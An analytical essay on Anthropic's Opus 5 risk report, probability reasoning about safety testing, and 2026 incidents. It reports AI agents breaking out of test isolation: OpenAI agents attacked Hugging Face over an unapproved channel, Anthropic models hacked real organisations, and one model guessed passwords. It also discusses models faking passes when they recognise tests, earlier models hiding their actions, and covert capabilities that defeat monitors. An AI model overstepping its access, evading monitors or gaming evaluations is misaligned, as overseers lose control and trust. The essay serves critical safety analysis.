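Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model's hacking abilities and some of its behaviour. The 2025 pilot report had received more scrutiny, with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report. thezvi notes that it didn't, and thinks it should next time.

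Anthropic's staff are well placed to test its models because they can examine the training data, read records of how the model behaves at work and look at its internal calculations. But they also work for a company that makes money by releasing the model, and an outsider who sees only the finished card can't tell which tests they decided not to run. Anthropic has published Claude's reviews of the company's assessments, and thezvi credits one with raising a fair concern. But a model that Anthropic trained in much the same way as its other models may miss the same things they do.

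### The listed scenarios

Anthropic has at least written down its scenarios. Its August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could help bring about a catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, either on all projects or on selected ones. It could plant flaws in code or in training data that would help a later misaligned model. It could escape to outside computers or keep running unmonitored inside the company. It could also undermine other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

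thezvi finds the list useful but doubts that ruling out these eight routes rules out the rest. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight in mind, so they say little about how it would cope with a ninth. He compares this with judging a student only on questions the student has already practised, or in his terms, without a "held out test set". He also objects that the list is about intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, although most of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer seemed to him incidental to some other aim.

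Three Mile Island exposed a similar gap in the Reactor Safety Study. The gap is probably wider for AI, because a reactor's designers know what each part is for, while AI developers train a model and then try to find out what it does. A list of eight scenarios is still much better than none, because critics can say which ones look wrong and what is missing, as thezvi has done.

### What clean tests prove

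Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 1.2 billion times, that rate would produce 360,000 failures.

The true rate may be far lower. But even a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would mean about 1,200 failures in 1.2 billion uses, and 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure that rare. The developer would need about 3 million test runs without a failure to rule out a higher rate. These failures matter because the rating is about actions that might be impossible to undo, whereas 1,200 bad answers from most products would only be a nuisance.

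In 2026, according to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and in three of those cases, or about 1 in 47,000, a model hacked a real target. A developer who had checked only 10,000 of these runs would probably have found no such incident and felt reassured. The chance of finding none would have been 81% if every run carried the same risk, though the risk surely varied.

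The figures also hold only if the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 10,000 runs with no observed failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000.

Monitoring catches some failures. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Opus 5, the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to get into a service it wasn't authorized to use. Anthropic puts the rate at under 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, which allows up to 100,000 attempts per billion responses. The company says these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and that monitoring found no malicious actions and no attempts to evade oversight. A low rate of small failures is good evidence about small failures but weaker evidence about catastrophic ones, because no one knows how often small failures lead to catastrophes.

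### Tests that a model can recognise

More runs won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Anthropic found elevated levels of it in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. To make its tests harder to recognise, Anthropic used its own code and real working sessions, choosing sessions that gave the model a particularly good opportunity to undermine its safety work. The company concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its assessment.

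thezvi disagrees, and his reason is worth working through. A harmless model behaves well whether or not it recognises the test. A dangerous one has a motive to behave well only when it does. So the models for which evaluation awareness matters most are the ones the test is meant to catch.

Suppose that before testing there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2%. If a dangerous model can usually recognise the test and fake a pass, so that it passes 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.8%. The test result alone isn't enough to tell how well a dangerous model could fake a pass.

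Realistic tests are more useful than a larger number of artificial ones. If a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests, at most 1,000 of 10,000 runs without misbehaviour are evidence of how it behaves unobserved. Its rate of misbehaviour when unobserved could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Even those 1,000 runs may differ from the situations that matter, since a model might behave well in ordinary office work and misbehave only when it could gain a great deal.

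### One claim that supports the others

In August, Anthropic defined the risk from each kind of misalignment as the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then argued that enough of these numbers are small for the overall risk to be low. thezvi accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, because nobody knows how to measure its inputs.

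Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its developers without leaving signs they would notice. If models can't do this, the absence of signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's evidence is mainly that its models are poor at complicated reasoning they don't write down and at disguising what they do. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 acted undetected more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.

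Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about the model's covert capabilities did. Reactor engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Suppose there are three reasons to expect no disaster: the model has no harmful aims, monitors would catch it acting on any it did have, and staff would stop it in time. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the three are independent, all of them fail 1 time in 8,000. But if there is a 2% chance that the model has covert capabilities good enough to defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 50. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, nearly all of the risk comes from the shared claim, so testing that claim further would be most useful.

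Anthropic made two discoveries in 2026 that bear on how often its analysis goes wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the first, that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its filters for biological weapons. The gap lasted eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that this discovery led it to revise an earlier rating for the worse. The second discovery was the evaluations with open internet access.

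In both cases, a safeguard the company had counted on was absent for months, though neither mistake shows that a model was hiding anything. An outsider applying the formula for flawed arguments could hardly put the chance of a serious flaw in this analysis as low as 1 in 1,000. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is seriously flawed, and the chance of a serious flaw is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,200, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

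### Capability thresholds

Developers also use capability thresholds. A developer names an ability that would make a disaster possible, without estimating how likely the disaster is, and promises to have certain protections in place before deploying any model with that ability.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Opus 5 reaches this threshold, so it assumes the model does and applies the corresponding protections. A model reaches the second if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon, and Anthropic decided that Opus 5 does not reach it.

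That second decision rests partly on judgement. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic still considered it the weaker model. One reason was a small experiment that gave each model a day and $10,000 to plan a harmless protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single attempt. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one of its two attempts and none in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale, and two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Anthropic also had its staff's wider experience of Opus 5 getting stuck checking its own work, which may be better evidence, but outsiders can't verify it.

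A third threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic used to test models on a series of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be close to the threshold. Opus 5 now beats the best human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so they can no longer show that a model is far from crossing it. The company now relies on its staff's impression that the model is nowhere near replacing them, and on internal measures that it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons.

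A threshold can trigger protections before anyone knows the odds of disaster, but it works only while there is a test that models can still fail. A developer that writes both the threshold and the test can also change either one when a model gets close. thezvi observes that Anthropic reworded its thresholds between reports, and he expects any leading developer to find a way around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model had technically crossed. He also expects leading developers to act on an obvious danger that the wording doesn't cover, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

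### Risk models and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues argue that a model's ability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. A test score can show that a model knows a lot of virology, but working out the risk also requires knowing how many people would try to misuse that knowledge, how often safeguards would stop them, and how much damage those who weren't stopped would do. Touzet and colleagues want developers to write out each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate every step, as reactor engineers do with event trees.

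In a made-up example, people give a model 1.2 billion tasks a year, and it attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10 million. That makes 120 attempts a year. If monitors miss a tenth of them, 12 get through, and if 1 in 1,000 of those ends in catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1.2%.

A developer could estimate the share of harmful attempts that monitors miss by planting some and counting how many are caught. The rate of attempts is harder to estimate, because no practical number of tests could establish a rate as low as 1 in 10 million. There is no record from which to estimate the last step. The steps also may not be independent. A model that can fool the monitors once may be able to fool them every time, in which case all 120 attempts would get through and the yearly chance would rise to about 11%.

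Touzet and colleagues find that most published work covers one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and doesn't trace the full path to harm. They say researchers still need, among other things, a tested way to estimate real-world harm from laboratory scores and better methods for handling steps that depend on each other.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's August report is close to one, since it sets out numbered claims with evidence for each. Critics can therefore challenge a particular claim, which is harder to do with a general assurance. But someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may not look for every way it could fail. Touzet and colleagues therefore think risk models should supply safety cases with scenarios and numbers, and that a safety case can't replace a risk model.

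| Method | What it provides | What is still missing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A trigger for protections, without needing the odds | Tests that the best models still fail |
| Risk model | The paths to harm, with a probability and a size for each | Data for most of the steps |
| Safety case | An argument whose claims critics can check | Assurance that the list of dangers is complete |

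Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five industries combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements for outcomes they consider unacceptable. Engineers can often show that a design meets such a requirement because they chose how each part works. Nobody can yet do that for the behaviour of a large AI model, and Touzet and colleagues want research into systems that would allow it. In the meantime, a developer can put firm barriers around a model, for example by cutting a test off from the internet. This doesn't require understanding the model, but somebody has to check that the connection is closed.

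They also suggest that developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. No calculation can set that level, and until society agrees on one, a developer that calls a risk "low" is also deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think the whole approach focuses too much on the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy), they argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, their deadlines and what their employer rewards. A system can cause an accident even when every component works to its specification. On this view, Anthropic's report that Opus 5 is its most aligned model yet on an automated audit describes only one component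 of the system.

One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable partly because it had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in ways that pilots didn't know about. AI developers reason similarly. Anthropic rated Opus 5's risk "very low" largely because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and seemed no worse behaved, and Fable 5's rating built on the one for Mythos Preview.

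Such comparisons are sensible when the models are alike, and they save a lot of repeated work. But small differences can add up. If each new model were 20% riskier than the last and the tests couldn't detect a difference that small, every comparison would come out as "no worse", and after ten new models the risk would be about six times as high.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a medical program meant to find the patients who most needed care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Test scores are a similarly indirect measure of an AI system's risk, and a developer who worries about safety can still choose a poor test.

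They recommend senior staff whose job is safety, clear records of who is responsible for each requirement, and honest self-examination after near misses. They also want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. They believe that people knew about the risks behind the best-known disasters beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. That is true of several, but anyone who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings, just as the engineers who studied only damaged Shuttle flights missed the effect of temperature. To judge how well warnings predict disaster, we also need to count the ones that people ignored without harm.

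Their argument is more doubtful where they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions draw attention away from real systems. The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to fit into this division between risk from AI itself and risk from real systems. They happened partly because barriers were faulty and human review was slow, as Kroll and colleagues would expect, and partly because AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

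### Two failures of isolation

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had assumed the agents were isolated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

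Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. thezvi describes a series of failures at OpenAI that led up to the break-in, including accidental corruption of its models' training process.

Anthropic then reviewed its past evaluations and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Staff had meant to keep the tests off the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had also had a warning about the models themselves, having reported in its assessment of Mythos Preview that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively covered up what they did. It didn't think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

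Neither event came near to a global catastrophe, and nobody knows what fraction of such events would. But both count against the claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model in time. thezvi asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something subtler, when it hadn't noticed 141,006 cases of unintended internet access until events at another company prompted it to look. Anthropic could answer that it had set up its monitoring to find misaligned behaviour in everyday work, and that a configuration mistake in a test is a different problem, but a company can lose control of a model through either one.

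Anthropic published the Opus 5 card six days before it disclosed the break-ins, so a reader who accepted the "very low" rating on 24 July was relying on an account of the company's safeguards that was about to change.

### The pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the August measures themselves, and the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the September ones.

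| When (2026) | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic was responding to its own break-ins | Halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot | Stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
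| Late September | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Shelved the public release planned for October |

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Associated Press linked it to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September.

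### Learning, or getting used to it

The developers can make a good case that they are learning. They published embarrassing details, some of which they didn't have to disclose. Anthropic raised its risk rating. OpenAI gave up a product launch, a much bigger sacrifice than adding a sentence to a report. It also reacted faster than Anthropic. It announced a broad pause within five days of the September incident, while Anthropic's break-ins had gone unnoticed since April. Even thezvi, who disputes much of the August report, became slightly more optimistic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them.

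The other reading is that AI companies are going through what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The best evidence is in the Opus 5 card, where Anthropic describes the rate of unwanted attempts to slip past network restrictions as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Anthropic also mentions an early version of Opus 5 that lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. It then says that it doesn't regard occasional actions of this kind, in pursuit of a task, as a significant risk. NASA's engineers reasoned in the same way when they judged new O-ring damage by comparing it with earlier damage.

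Anthropic tolerates corner-cutting because a model that does it to finish a job isn't pursuing a hidden plan, and because the company's threat model is about large, irreversible harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have been trying to do well on a task.

Raising the rating doesn't settle the question either, because what matters is what the worse rating prevents. NASA also gave its booster joint a worse rating and kept flying. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing its development work broadly. Anthropic may have several reasons for holding back Model 2, so it isn't clear that the rating prevented anything.

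In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far should lower our estimate of the risk only modestly while models keep getting more capable. A year without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the yearly risk is 1% and 90% likely if it is 10%, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1, and that evidence comes from weaker models.

The pauses are the strongest evidence of learning, because the companies delayed their own work to make them. NASA, by contrast, kept waiving its own ban on launches. But OpenAI's August repairs didn't stop another agent from getting past a restriction about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. That incident was much smaller than the one in July, perhaps because the new controls limited the damage, or perhaps by luck.

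We should learn more from how the September pause ends. OpenAI's August pause on training for deployment lasted two weeks. This one will last until OpenAI feels confident, and the company will judge that for itself unless it lets someone else do so. If it says beforehand what the new safeguards must achieve, and outside evaluators confirm that they achieve it, the case that OpenAI is learning will be much stronger. If training resumes on the company's word and agents get out again, the pauses will start to look like NASA's waivers.
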